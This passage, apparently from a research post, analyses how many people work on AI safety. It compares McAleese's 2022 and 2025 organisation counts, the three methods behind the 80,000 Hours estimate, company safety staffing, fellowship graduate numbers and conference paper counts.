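Another commenter noticed that the 2025 curves seemed to be levelling off. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't include organisations that would start later in the year. That explains only part of the levelling off, because the table has 15 organisations that started in 2024 and 5 that started in 2025, and allowing for the missing three months would raise the 5 to only about 7. New groups also take time to be noticed, and under the constant rule, a year in which existing organisations do most of the hiring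 shows little growth.

### How much of the rise is wider coverage

Matching the organisations in the two tables shows where the 604 people came from.

| Groups | 2022 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| 17 groups in both tables and still active | 167 | 223 |
| 4 groups that had closed or dropped out by 2025 | 30 | – |
| 20 groups that existed by 2022 but had no row then | – | 143 |
| 29 groups that started after 2022 | – | 238 |
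| People outside any listed group | 80 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The groups in both tables grew by only 10% a year. Apart and Anthropic account for 51 of the 56 people these groups gained, and the gains and losses at the others roughly cancel out. The count for the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 to 10, but the researcher there who commented called 10 a major undercount and estimated 18. Some of the apparent shrinkage therefore comes from a change in whom McAleese counted.

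New organisations are the largest source of growth. The AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which all test AI models, started in 2023 and have 100 people between them. Goodfire, an interpretability company that started in 2024, has 29. These are real additions to the field, although some of their staff must have come from groups in the 2022 table.

Coverage is in question only for the 143 people at groups that existed by 2022. Besides the Stanford Center for AI Safety, these groups include David Bau's interpretability group, with 12 people. McAleese should have counted whoever worked at these groups in 2022, but nobody knows how many people that was. The constant rule gives 143, and the straight-line rule gives about 37.

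Wider coverage therefore explains between 37 and 143 of the 327 people added, or roughly a tenth to two-fifths of the rise. Including those people in the 2022 total would raise it to between 314 and 420. Growth since then would be 24% a year from the lower total and 13% from the higher one.

The missing "Other" row has the opposite effect because it lowers the 2025 total. The row contained 80 people in 2022, and McAleese said one might be added to the 2025 count. If there were still 80 such people in 2025, the total would be 684, and growth with consistent coverage would be between 18% and 30% a year. Some people in the 2022 row probably worked with the 20 missing groups, which makes the true range a little higher. For example, MATS trainees were counted under "Other" in 2022, but MATS has its own row in 2025.

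McAleese's 21% is within this range, but partly by luck. The constant rule overstates the past size of old organisations, which lowers the growth rate and offsets much of the inflation from wider coverage.

Counting organisations requires no assumption about staff. McAleese's fitted curve shows the number of organisations growing by 24% a year. The two tables list 21 named groups in 2022 and 66 active ones in 2025, which implies growth of 46% a year, but part of that increase is 20 groups that McAleese had missed in 2022. The starting dates in the 2025 table alone give 39 groups in 2022 and growth of 19% a year since then. The average group has stayed at about nine people, so the field has grown mostly by adding groups.

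### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 model, with a growth rate of 28% a year, forecast 484 technical researchers for 2025. McAleese compared this with the 604 in the new table and put the error at about 20%.

Most of the forecast's error came from its starting point rather than its growth rate. A forecast of 484 after three years of 28% growth implies a starting point of about 231 in 2022, well below McAleese's own estimate of 277. The growth table differed from the main table because it left out several groups and still had the old figures for the Alignment Forum, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Starting from 277, the same growth rate would have given 581, within 4% of the new total.

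The 2025 total doesn't show that the model is accurate, because it covers more of the field than the 2022 total did. The full 2025 total is above the forecast, but leaving out the 20 groups that McAleese missed in 2022 reduces it to 461, slightly below the forecast.

In the 2022 post, McAleese predicted that the number of organisations would grow by 14% a year, from about 20 to 40 by 2029. By 2025 there were 66, or 46 without the groups that McAleese had missed, so the field passed 40 at least four years early. But McAleese's forecast of 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 still looks reasonable, since the total would reach 1,000 in the middle of 2028 if it grew by 21% a year from 604.

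### Whether the count is 50 to 100% too low

One commenter on the 2025 post noticed that McAleese kept revising past figures upwards. The new graph showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one showed fewer than 50. The commenter suggested that with each count, McAleese finds some people who have already been working on safety for years. If this keeps happening, the latest count must be missing people too. Based on the size of past revisions, the true figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

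McAleese called this a good observation and attributed the higher figures to the longer list of organisations and the new backfilling rule. McAleese didn't say which mattered more or whether an undercount of 50 to 100% was plausible.

Almost all of the revision for 2016 comes from the change of rule. The straight-line rule gives about 25 people for 2016 with the 2022 growth table and about 26 with the longer 2025 table, because few of the added organisations existed then. The constant rule gives 108 with the 2025 table.

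The constant rule would also keep raising past estimates even if McAleese had found every organisation. If Anthropic's safety staff doubled to 80 by the next count, the rule would put 80 people there in 2021, and the estimates for 2021 through 2025 would all rise by 40 without anyone having found overlooked researchers. So the commenter's figure of 50 to 100% mostly measures a change in the model.

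The revision for 2022 is better evidence, because it adds organisations that McAleese actually missed. The 37 to 143 people who worked at them would have raised the 2022 total by 13 to 52%. If the 2025 list is as incomplete as the 2022 list was, the true 2025 figure is between about 680 and 920, which barely reaches the bottom of the commenter's range. The 2025 list may well be more complete, since McAleese spent longer on organisations the second time and had an AI search tool and Kidd's data.

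There are stronger reasons to think that 604 is too low. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that the post counts only people at AI safety organisations, and so leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere, especially in universities. Some are fully focused on safety but don't describe their work that way. The same commenter said many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups, and another reader thought there were dozens of unlisted organisations doing at least some safety work. McAleese accepted that the count was a proxy for the size of the field and gave the example of an LLM researcher who spends half their time on ordinary benchmarks and half on new alignment methods. The 2025 count leaves this person out, although they should count as half an FTE.

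The total rises to 762, 26% more than McAleese's, after adding back 80 people outside organisations, doubling the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, and using the estimate of 18 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. An undercount of about a quarter is therefore easy to believe, though removing some of the field-building staff would reduce it. For the count to be 50% too low, universities, Chinese institutes and unlisted groups would need to have a further 140 FTEs or so, which seems quite possible. For it to be 100% too low, they would need to have a further 450 or so, and nobody in the discussion named enough groups to get close to that.

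## The 80,000 Hours estimate of 2023 and its three methods

Counting staff at safety organisations misses people who do similar work in ordinary university departments. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours tried to include some of them in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), which estimated a total of around 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical safety research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

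Hilton estimated the number in three ways and averaged the results. The first started from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field. The second adapted Gavin Leech's 2020 method, which adds a share of academic computer science, and the third adapted McAleese's organisation count from a few months earlier.

### Who counts as working directly

Hilton counted only the time people spent on work related to existential risk. The estimate excluded people still training for a career in the field, as well as machine-learning engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose.

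Hilton also excluded indirect work, though he acknowledged that the boundary was hard to draw. Much research on AI ethics and nearer-term safety, for example, probably helps a little with existential risk, as might preventing wars between great powers or improving how institutions make decisions.

It isn't clear that all three methods followed these rules. McAleese's count included people on training programmes, and Hilton's adapted version has only 10 fewer technical researchers, so it probably still includes most of the trainees.

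Hilton separately estimated that there were about 800 support staff in "complementary roles", by calculating the ratio of researchers to staff at organisations with enough data in AI Watch and applying it to the rest. The 90% interval was 2 to 2,357, so wide that the estimate is close to worthless. Adding the 800 to the 400 would still give a field of 1,200 people in January 2023, more than McAleese counted in 2025.

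### How the average comes to 400

| Method | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's count, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the means with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root:

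Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

Governance and strategy: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which rounds to 400, and the technical part is 74% of it.

A geometric mean suits guesses that could be wrong by a factor of two or three, because an estimate that is double the true number cancels one that is half of it. The ordinary average gives more weight to the highest number and would have put the total at about 460.

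### What AI Watch records

Issa Rice started AI Watch in October 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik. The site has no firm criteria for inclusion. Rice generally looks for some original public output on AI safety, such as a paper, a book, a Facebook post, or a substantial comment on somebody else's blog. Rice also notices whose names keep coming up in discussions and who attends relevant workshops.

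Some of these choices make the list too long for Hilton's purpose. Rice includes people who do general work such as office management. If an organisation works on several global catastrophic risks and Rice can't tell which staff work on AI, Rice includes all of them, and does the same for companies trying to build very general AI systems. The list also leaves out many individual researchers and interns, which makes it too short. Start and end dates are often missing, so a person who left the field years ago can look like a current member.

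Hilton therefore estimated how many FTEs at each organisation were working directly on existential risk, rather than using the raw total. These estimates are educated guesses, based mainly on how many staff AI Watch listed for each organisation overall, how many it listed for 2022 and how many were researchers.

Rice's practice of adding everyone may be why AI Watch gives the highest figure for governance, almost twice the figure from McAleese's count. Organisations that study many catastrophic risks tend to do strategy and policy work, so including all their staff would inflate the governance figure most. Hilton tried to correct for such overcounting, though, and it's hard to know how much remained.

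### The academics in Leech's method

Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* counts both dedicated safety researchers and academics whose ordinary research happens to help with safety. Perhaps a third of the dedicated work took place at universities, and Leech left it out of the academic count to avoid counting it twice.

Hilton changed Leech's guess at the relevant share of academic AI work to fit the narrower definition of direct work, and added an estimate for relevant academic work outside computer science. This gave 580 technical FTEs, more than twice McAleese's figure.

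The methods disagree mostly because they treat academics differently. For technical researchers, the Leech-based mean is 580, which is 313 more than the next highest, and the lowest is 196. AI Watch and McAleese's count, which both start from named people and organisations, differ by a factor of only 1.4. In governance and strategy, where computer scientists matter much less, the Leech-based figure falls between the other two.

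If the organisations on Leech's list had 196 to 267 technical staff, as the other methods suggest, academics would supply the remaining 313 to 384 FTEs. That is only 0.3 to 0.5% of the 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists Leech started from. Changing this share by a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate by about 80 to 100 people, and nobody knows the share anywhere near that precisely.

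Leech did a quick search for evidence that the share was above zero and found nine academic ideas with some bearing on alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning (working out an agent's goals from its behaviour) and adversarial training (training a system on inputs designed to make it fail). Leech also gave the example of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. McAleese's 2025 table includes the same centre, so estimators differ on whether such work is part of the core field or a useful by-product of academia.

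One of the commenters who wanted a steeper discount than Leech's 80% guessed that dedicated safety groups did about 70% of the work by value. If there were 100 dedicated researchers and 900 relevant academics (the second number is invented), that share would mean a discount of about 95%. Another commenter was unsure whether doing the research for other reasons made it 10% or 98% less useful.

A headcount requires no discount for usefulness, but Hilton's rule against counting indirect work raises a similar problem. Leech wanted to include academics who make image classifiers more robust without considering existential risk, but their work seems to be indirect under Hilton's rule. The figure of 580 depends on how Hilton settled such cases, and a stricter reading of the rule could bring it close to the other two figures.

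Leech's method also leaves out industry. Leech estimated from paper counts that commercial AI research was about a tenth the size of academic research. A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospitals objected that companies do a lot of robustness work because their products need it, much of which never becomes a paper.

Leech later commented of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right, and it is a reason to be wary of the 580 figure in particular.

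### Why 300 became 400

Until 19 December 2022, the 80,000 Hours profile on AI risk gave a figure of 300 people, about two thirds of them technical. Hilton described the new figure of 400 as an improved estimate "rather than a notable change in the number of researchers". The apparent 33% growth from 2022 to 2023 comes entirely from a change of method.

The old figure implies about 200 technical researchers and 100 others, compared with 312 and 107 in the new one, so almost all of the increase is in technical researchers. The old technical figure is very close to the 196 that Hilton got from AI Watch, and *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives AI Watch as the source of the old estimate. Hilton seems to have reached a higher number mainly by adding two sources with higher counts. The 90% interval narrowed from 100–1,500 to 200–1,000.

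The earlier estimate had taken three or four hours, and the new one took about two days. Hilton didn't think further work was worthwhile, because the field is highly neglected whether it has 300 people or 400. More time also wouldn't have filled the gaps in the data or settled who should be counted.

Stopping there is reasonable if the estimate is only meant to show that the field is small. But one reader, Sanjay, asked whether 80,000 Hours would like the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources that went into similar problems in the past. An error of 100 people hardly matters when compared with a target of that size.

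### Whether the methods are independent

Averaging the three estimates helps less if they share errors, and they cover many of the same organisations. Leech's description of dedicated safety work names the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and McAleese's table has a row for each. Rice wrote that AI Watch covers the main AI safety organisations.

The methods use somewhat different evidence about those organisations. McAleese relied most on staff pages, while Rice collected names from public writing and discussion. Their errors in counting DeepMind staff could therefore differ and partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. Averaging can't correct for an organisation that is missing from all three because nobody making the estimates had heard of it.

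The earlier figure of 300 had looked better supported than it was, largely because two publications that gave it had used the same database, AI Watch. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* pointed out that an official introduction to effective altruism gave about 300, as did the 80,000 Hours profile. The introduction cited AI Watch among a few other sources. As far as the commenter could tell, AI Watch was the profile's only source for the figure.

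The later figure of 400 has a milder version of this problem. McAleese and Hilton both arrived at 400, but McAleese's count is one of Hilton's three inputs. Leaving out each input in turn shows how much it matters:

| Inputs | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 312 | 107 | 419 |
| Without AI Watch | 394 | 90 | 484 |
| Without Leech's method | 229 | 111 | 340 |
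| Without McAleese's count | 337 | 123 | 460 |

Hilton would have got about 460 without McAleese's figure, so the two estimates don't agree only because Hilton used it. The agreement is partly luck, because the high Leech-based figure and the low AI Watch figure happen to balance around McAleese's. The total stays between 340 and 484, well inside the published interval.

The width of that interval also depends on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. The upper ends of the three technical estimates are about 7, 15 and 5 times their lower ends. With each estimate treated as lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as Hilton did, the combined upper end would be about 3.4 times the lower one if the errors were unrelated, and about 8 times if they all moved together. Including governance would reduce both ratios slightly. Hilton's interval of 200 to 1,000 has a ratio of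 5, which allows for quite a lot of shared error.

### Estimating from overlapping lists

There is a standard way to estimate how many people are missing from every list, which ecologists use to count animals. It needs two lists of names and the number of names that appear on both:

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of names that appear on both lists, and N is the size of the whole field.

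As an example with invented numbers, suppose one list has 200 safety researchers, another has 150, and 60 people are on both. The first list contains 60 of the 150 people on the second, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of the whole field, the field has 200/0.4 = 500 people. The two lists together have 290 different names, so 210 people are on neither.

This works only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. That is usually untrue of lists of safety researchers, because the people who compile them read the same forums and know the same organisations. People well known in that community will be on both lists, while people outside it will probably be on neither. This makes the overlap, m, too large, and because m is in the denominator, N is too low.

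The error can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of the field's 800 people belong to the community around the safety forums and the other 500 don't.

| | Community (300 people) | Everyone else (500 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| On the second list | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Expected on both | 81 | about 1 | 82 |

The formula gives 200 × 150/82 ≈ 366 people, less than half the true number. This estimate covers roughly the community and leaves out everyone else. A third list from the same forums wouldn't help much, but a list of authors from machine-learning conferences might.

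Names that don't belong on a list have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 50 of the 200 people in the first example had left the field, and none of them was on the second list, the correct estimate would be 150 × 150/60 = 375 instead of 500. This would be a serious problem with AI Watch, whose raw count in 2020 included inactive people and people working on other risks.

Leech's post gives the lengths of four overlapping lists but not the number of shared names, which the formula requires. One list had 94 Alignment Forum authors, and another had about 110 researchers from an annual literature review. An overlap of 30 names would imply a field of about 345 people, and an overlap of 60 would imply about 172. Most of the researchers in the review had ties to effective altruism, so the true overlap was probably large and the resulting estimate would probably have been too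 low.

Hilton spent two days on the work, and it would have been useful to match the names in AI Watch against McAleese's as well. Even a biased answer would give a rough minimum, as long as someone first removed the people who had left.

### The later figure of a few thousand

80,000 Hours no longer uses the estimate of 400. In October 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* announced a replacement for the 2022 article that contained Hilton's estimate. The organisation's current profile, *Loss of control*, estimates that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks now". At least one secondary source has reported this as "several thousand people", which suggests a somewhat higher number.

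The same estimate appears in Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) as the number of people focusing on the most important risks raised by artificial general intelligence. Neither article gives an interval or explains how 80,000 Hours reached the number. Both cite the total of 1,100 from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and argue that it may be too low because it includes only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations.

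The definition has also become broader. Hilton counted FTEs working directly on existential risk, while the new figure is a headcount and covers "major AI risks". Qureshi's list of the most worrying challenges includes small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and the welfare of AI systems. 80,000 Hours notes that not everyone in its estimate focuses on power-seeking AI, although the profile has narrowed to that subject.

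It is therefore a mistake to calculate a growth rate from the estimates of 400 and a few thousand. Some of the increase is real, some comes from including groups that don't use the AI safety label, and some comes from counting more kinds of risk, but 80,000 Hours doesn't separate the three.

The 80,000 Hours profile also gives the 2022 figure as 300, an estimate that Hilton replaced with 400 in December of that year. Growth from 300 to McAleese's 2025 figure of 1,100 would be 54% a year, compared with 40% starting from 400.

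A reader of Hilton's post had asked for a comparison with other causes, and the current profile makes one with The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with about 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Even under the new estimate, the number of people working on AI risk is roughly the size of that one charity's staff. The estimate does reach the few thousand FTEs that McAleese suggested as a minimum, if most of the people counted work on the problem full-time and McAleese meant the same broad group.

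Better estimates may exist, because Todd told a reader on Substack that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer ones from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions), though nobody had published them. Todd was fairly confident that the number of people working on misalignment alone was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, and thought many of the other risks got less attention. That is a little higher than the profile's figure, which spreads a few thousand people across all the major risks. Todd relied on personal knowledge of the organisations, so this estimate probably has the same gaps as the lists.

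## Company safety staff and fellowship graduates in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a full count of AI safety researchers for 2026. In late April, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found no reliable figure for how many people worked in it full-time, and said somebody should publish one. The latest good estimate the contributor knew of was Hilton's, from January 2023, which the review mistakenly credits to Benjamin Todd. The review doesn't mention McAleese's newer count, from 2025.

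Besides the "few thousand" from 80,000 Hours, some figures for 2026 cover parts of the field. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Parmy Olson counted safety staff at four large AI companies, and the review's author estimated how many people would finish research training programmes during the year. Olson's count and the training estimate are hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 604 technical staff.

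### Olson's count at four companies

Olson called the column's staffing figures "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up 3.4% of the workforce.

Mentat notes that Olson didn't disclose a counting method or define "safety role". The term could cover alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy work, or trust and safety, which deals with users who abuse a product.

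McAleese's table has 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, less than a quarter of Olson's 373. The counts are only six months apart, and even at 30% annual growth, 85 people would have become about 97 by March 2026, so nearly all of the difference must come from whom each of them counted. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the field's total by 48%, to about 890. That increase is just below the range suggested by the commenter who thought McAleese's count was 50 to 100% too low. But some of the 373 probably do work that McAleese would deliberately exclude.

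The 3.4% share is less informative than the count because its denominator includes sales, legal and office staff, so it doesn't compare safety researchers with the people making models more capable. If a third of the 11,000 employees did research (a hypothetical share), the 373 would equal about 10% of them. The safety share would also fall if a company doubled its sales force without changing its research teams. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026, which could have this effect.

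Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, although it isn't clear whether these two figures are Olson's. If they are, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, compared with 70 in McAleese's table.

The figures for OpenAI show how much the definition matters:

| Year | Safety staff at OpenAI | Who is in the figure |
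|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | McAleese's estimate of safety researchers |
| 2024 | 80 | A safety team that included people working on offensive language and copyright |
| 2025 | 15 | McAleese's estimate of full-time technical safety staff |
| 2026 | About 200 | Safety roles without a definition, from Mentat |

The two broad figures suggest that safety staff more than doubled in two years, while McAleese's two suggest a small fall over three. Both could be right, because a company can lose people who study the long-term problem while hiring many more to prevent problems with its current products. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left OpenAI.

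### Staff who move between safety and other work

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff twice in the summer of 2026, though by its own account it did so only once. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

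The work of Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, had covered model alignment, reward systems that train models with written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities. McAleese's definition would probably include only some of the people doing this work, so even a complete staff list for the unit wouldn't give a count that fits the definition.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi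 Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper didn't withdraw its report, but it and OpenAI agree on who now does the work.

Suppose the team had 20 people and no one was hired or left. Three reasonable counting methods could still give different results for August. A count of people on dedicated teams would have fallen from 20 in June to zero in August, if the newspaper is right. A headcount of everyone doing the work would have stayed at 20. An FTE count would give 10 if each person now spends half the week on something else.

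Post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a usable product, is even harder to classify. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described research and implementation as separate jobs at the leading AI companies. Researchers try out new safety ideas, and implementation staff build them into products without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests while keeping it good at coding is doing both safety work and product work.

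Companies mostly fill implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Safety staffing can therefore grow without new hires, and anyone who tracks job adverts or graduates of training programmes will miss that growth.

McAleese counts security staff, another borderline group, but the 2025 agenda review leaves them out. The spring review cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the posts at AI companies required information-security skills. If companies employ security staff in roughly that proportion, counting them could greatly change a company's figure.

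### More graduates than the field can absorb

In a research fellowship, a newcomer works on a project with an experienced mentor, often for about three months. According to the spring review's forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. At 21% growth, the 604 technical staff in McAleese's estimate would increase by about 127 in a year, or one for every 16 to 20 fellowship graduates.

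The review doesn't show how its author reached the estimate, and notes that "research" in its sources sometimes includes law and policy. It separately describes 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, with perhaps 500 fellows a year in total. If the larger estimate includes them, 1,500 to 2,000 technical fellows remain, still at least 12 times the expected growth.

Some people must finish more than one programme, and someone who finishes two in the same year counts as two graduates. Most fellows probably don't do this, because many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although finishing one should help with getting into the next. Even if every fellow did two, there would be 1,000 to 1,250 people, or eight to ten times the expected growth.

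The length of the programmes matters more for FTEs. A person who trains full-time for three months supplies a quarter of an FTE that year. If all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows did this, they would supply 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as everyone in McAleese's table. Half-time training would supply 250 to 313. The table's five field-building organisations have 83 FTEs in total, including permanent staff, so the table must leave out most of the fellows' labour. Some readers would agree with leaving it out, because a beginner's first project may produce little useful research.

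Short programmes don't explain what happens to fellows afterwards, though. Besides the 127 new jobs, existing jobs open up when people leave. If a fifth of the 604 people left every year, which seems high, there would be about 121 more openings, or 248 in total. Even if fellows filled all of them, only 10 to 12% of fellows would get a job at an organisation McAleese counted.

The remaining possibility is that the base of 604 is far too small. The table below shows how large the technical field would have to be if the fellows who stay increased it by 21%. It does not count people who leave the field or enter it by other routes.

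| Assumption about fellows | People who stay | Size of field needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each does one programme, and 80% stay | 1,600–2,000 | 7,600–9,500 |
| Each does two programmes, and 80% stay | 800–1,000 | 3,800–4,800 |
| Each does two programmes, and 40% stay | 400–500 | 1,900–2,400 |
| Each does two programmes, and 10% stay | 100–125 | 480–600 |

The first row is hard to believe, since nobody has suggested a technical field of 8,000 people. The third is compatible with 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand. McAleese's figure requires something like the last row, in which fellows repeat programmes as often as possible and nine out of ten leave. The training numbers are therefore some evidence that the field is much bigger than 604, but estimating how much bigger would require data on what the fellows do next.

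The 21% growth rate may also be out of date. According to the spring review, Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, tripled in the same time. These teams are small, but their grants pay for research jobs. If the field grew by 50% in 2026 instead, a base of 604 people would gain 302, which is still only 12 to 15% of the expected number of graduates.

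### The 80% retention figure

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. Chris Clay compiled information about alumni of several technical and governance programmes and also got around 80%, but gave several reasons to doubt the figure. According to the spring review, the rate across all advanced fellowships is very unlikely to be much higher and could well be lower.

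One reason is that MATS is among the most prestigious programmes, so employers may prefer its graduates. Short or remote programmes probably do worse, as do those that admit people with less interest in the field's goals. The 80% figure also comes from people who finished before 2025, when fewer graduates were competing with them.

MATS also says that 10% of the same alumni founded an AI safety organisation, which helps test whether its results apply to other programmes. If 10% of the 2026 fellows did the same, there would be 200 to 250 founders. With two or three founders per organisation, they would start roughly 70 to 125 organisations in one year, more than the 66 active technical organisations in McAleese's table. The review's author guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year. The MATS founding rate therefore clearly doesn't apply to all the 2026 fellows,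 and the 80% figure may not either.

The share of fellows who go on to work in the field also depends on how that is defined. It could include someone who spent six months on a small grant and then took a job elsewhere, or someone who only moved to another fellowship. Some fellows may have already worked on safety before they started, so they would not add to the field by staying in it. A more useful figure for a headcount would be the share of fellows new to the field who hold a full-time safety job two years later.

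### Too few people to supervise juniors

Most of the people MATS Research interviewed said their organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately, which rules out most new graduates.

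A simple model shows why more fellowships wouldn't fix this. If S senior researchers can each supervise m juniors, and a junior needs supervision for d years, then the field can take on

J = S × m / d

juniors a year. With 120 senior researchers, two juniors each and two years of supervision (all invented numbers), J is 120. Doubling the number of graduates changes none of the three inputs. Training people until they need less supervision does help, because it lowers d, and so does training supervisors. The spring review argues that research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

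If each mentor took five fellows a year, the fellowship programmes would need 400 to 500 mentors. That is most of the people in McAleese's table, and many of them are juniors. So either some mentors take far more than five fellows, or many mentors work at places that McAleese didn't count.

Employers cope with the shortage by relying on people they trust. According to MATS Research, they give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to hearing from a respected colleague who has, than to publications or interviews. A fellowship gives a mentor several months to watch someone work, but some employers thought three months was too short to tell who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research from each.

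A few large organisations, by contrast, had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on the number of posts in each team stopped them from hiring.

The interviews are better evidence about what employers want than about how many people they will hire. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and describes the results as impressions. It also runs one of the programmes under discussion and asked for donations in the same post. The spring review's conclusions about senior staff are similar, but its author says much of it relies on material from MATS and Ryan Kidd, so the two sources aren't independent.

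### When AI agents do some of the research

A headcount measures research capacity well only if output per person stays roughly constant. Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. They were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features on their own.

Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the agent's code as it was, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, which would leave even fewer posts for new fellows.

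The mix of staff therefore matters more than before. As an invented example, suppose everyone used to produce one unit of research a year, and agents triple a senior researcher's output but raise a junior's by only 20%.

| Team | Headcount | Output before agents | Output with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 senior, 80 junior | 100 | 100 | 156 |
| 50 senior, 50 junior | 100 | 100 | 210 |
| 40 senior, no juniors | 40 | 40 | 120 |

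The first two teams have the same headcount, but the second now does about a third more research. The 40 senior researchers alone produce more than a team of 100 did before. A field that hired fewer people could therefore be doing more research, and a count like McAleese's would show only the slower hiring.

Most employers still wanted people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI agents take over more of the daily experimental work. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in its 2024 report had held up, MATS Research said that it hadn't formally checked, but that the types of researcher it described still seemed sound. It added that new agendas might speed up progress if AI can do much of the work they propose.

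## Counts of papers and authors

Papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish full lists of what they accept. In 2026, a group posting on the Effective Altruism Forum used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. It classed 2,328 as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, nearly doubling each year on average. By comparison, McAleese's two headcounts imply growth of 30% a year.

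### The 2026 conference count

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and other risks from the most capable systems); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. The group published its instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, and acknowledged the boundaries between safety and the neighbouring classes were fuzzy.

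Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, made a similar count to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. (None of the safety abstracts named a Black community.) Silva and Oduro covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including the same three, and found 2,182 safety papers out of 69,290. The shares are very close:

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Silva and Oduro's share, ten conferences |
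|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The two projects used nearly identical classes and topics, and both used DeepSeek models, so they probably share some mistakes.

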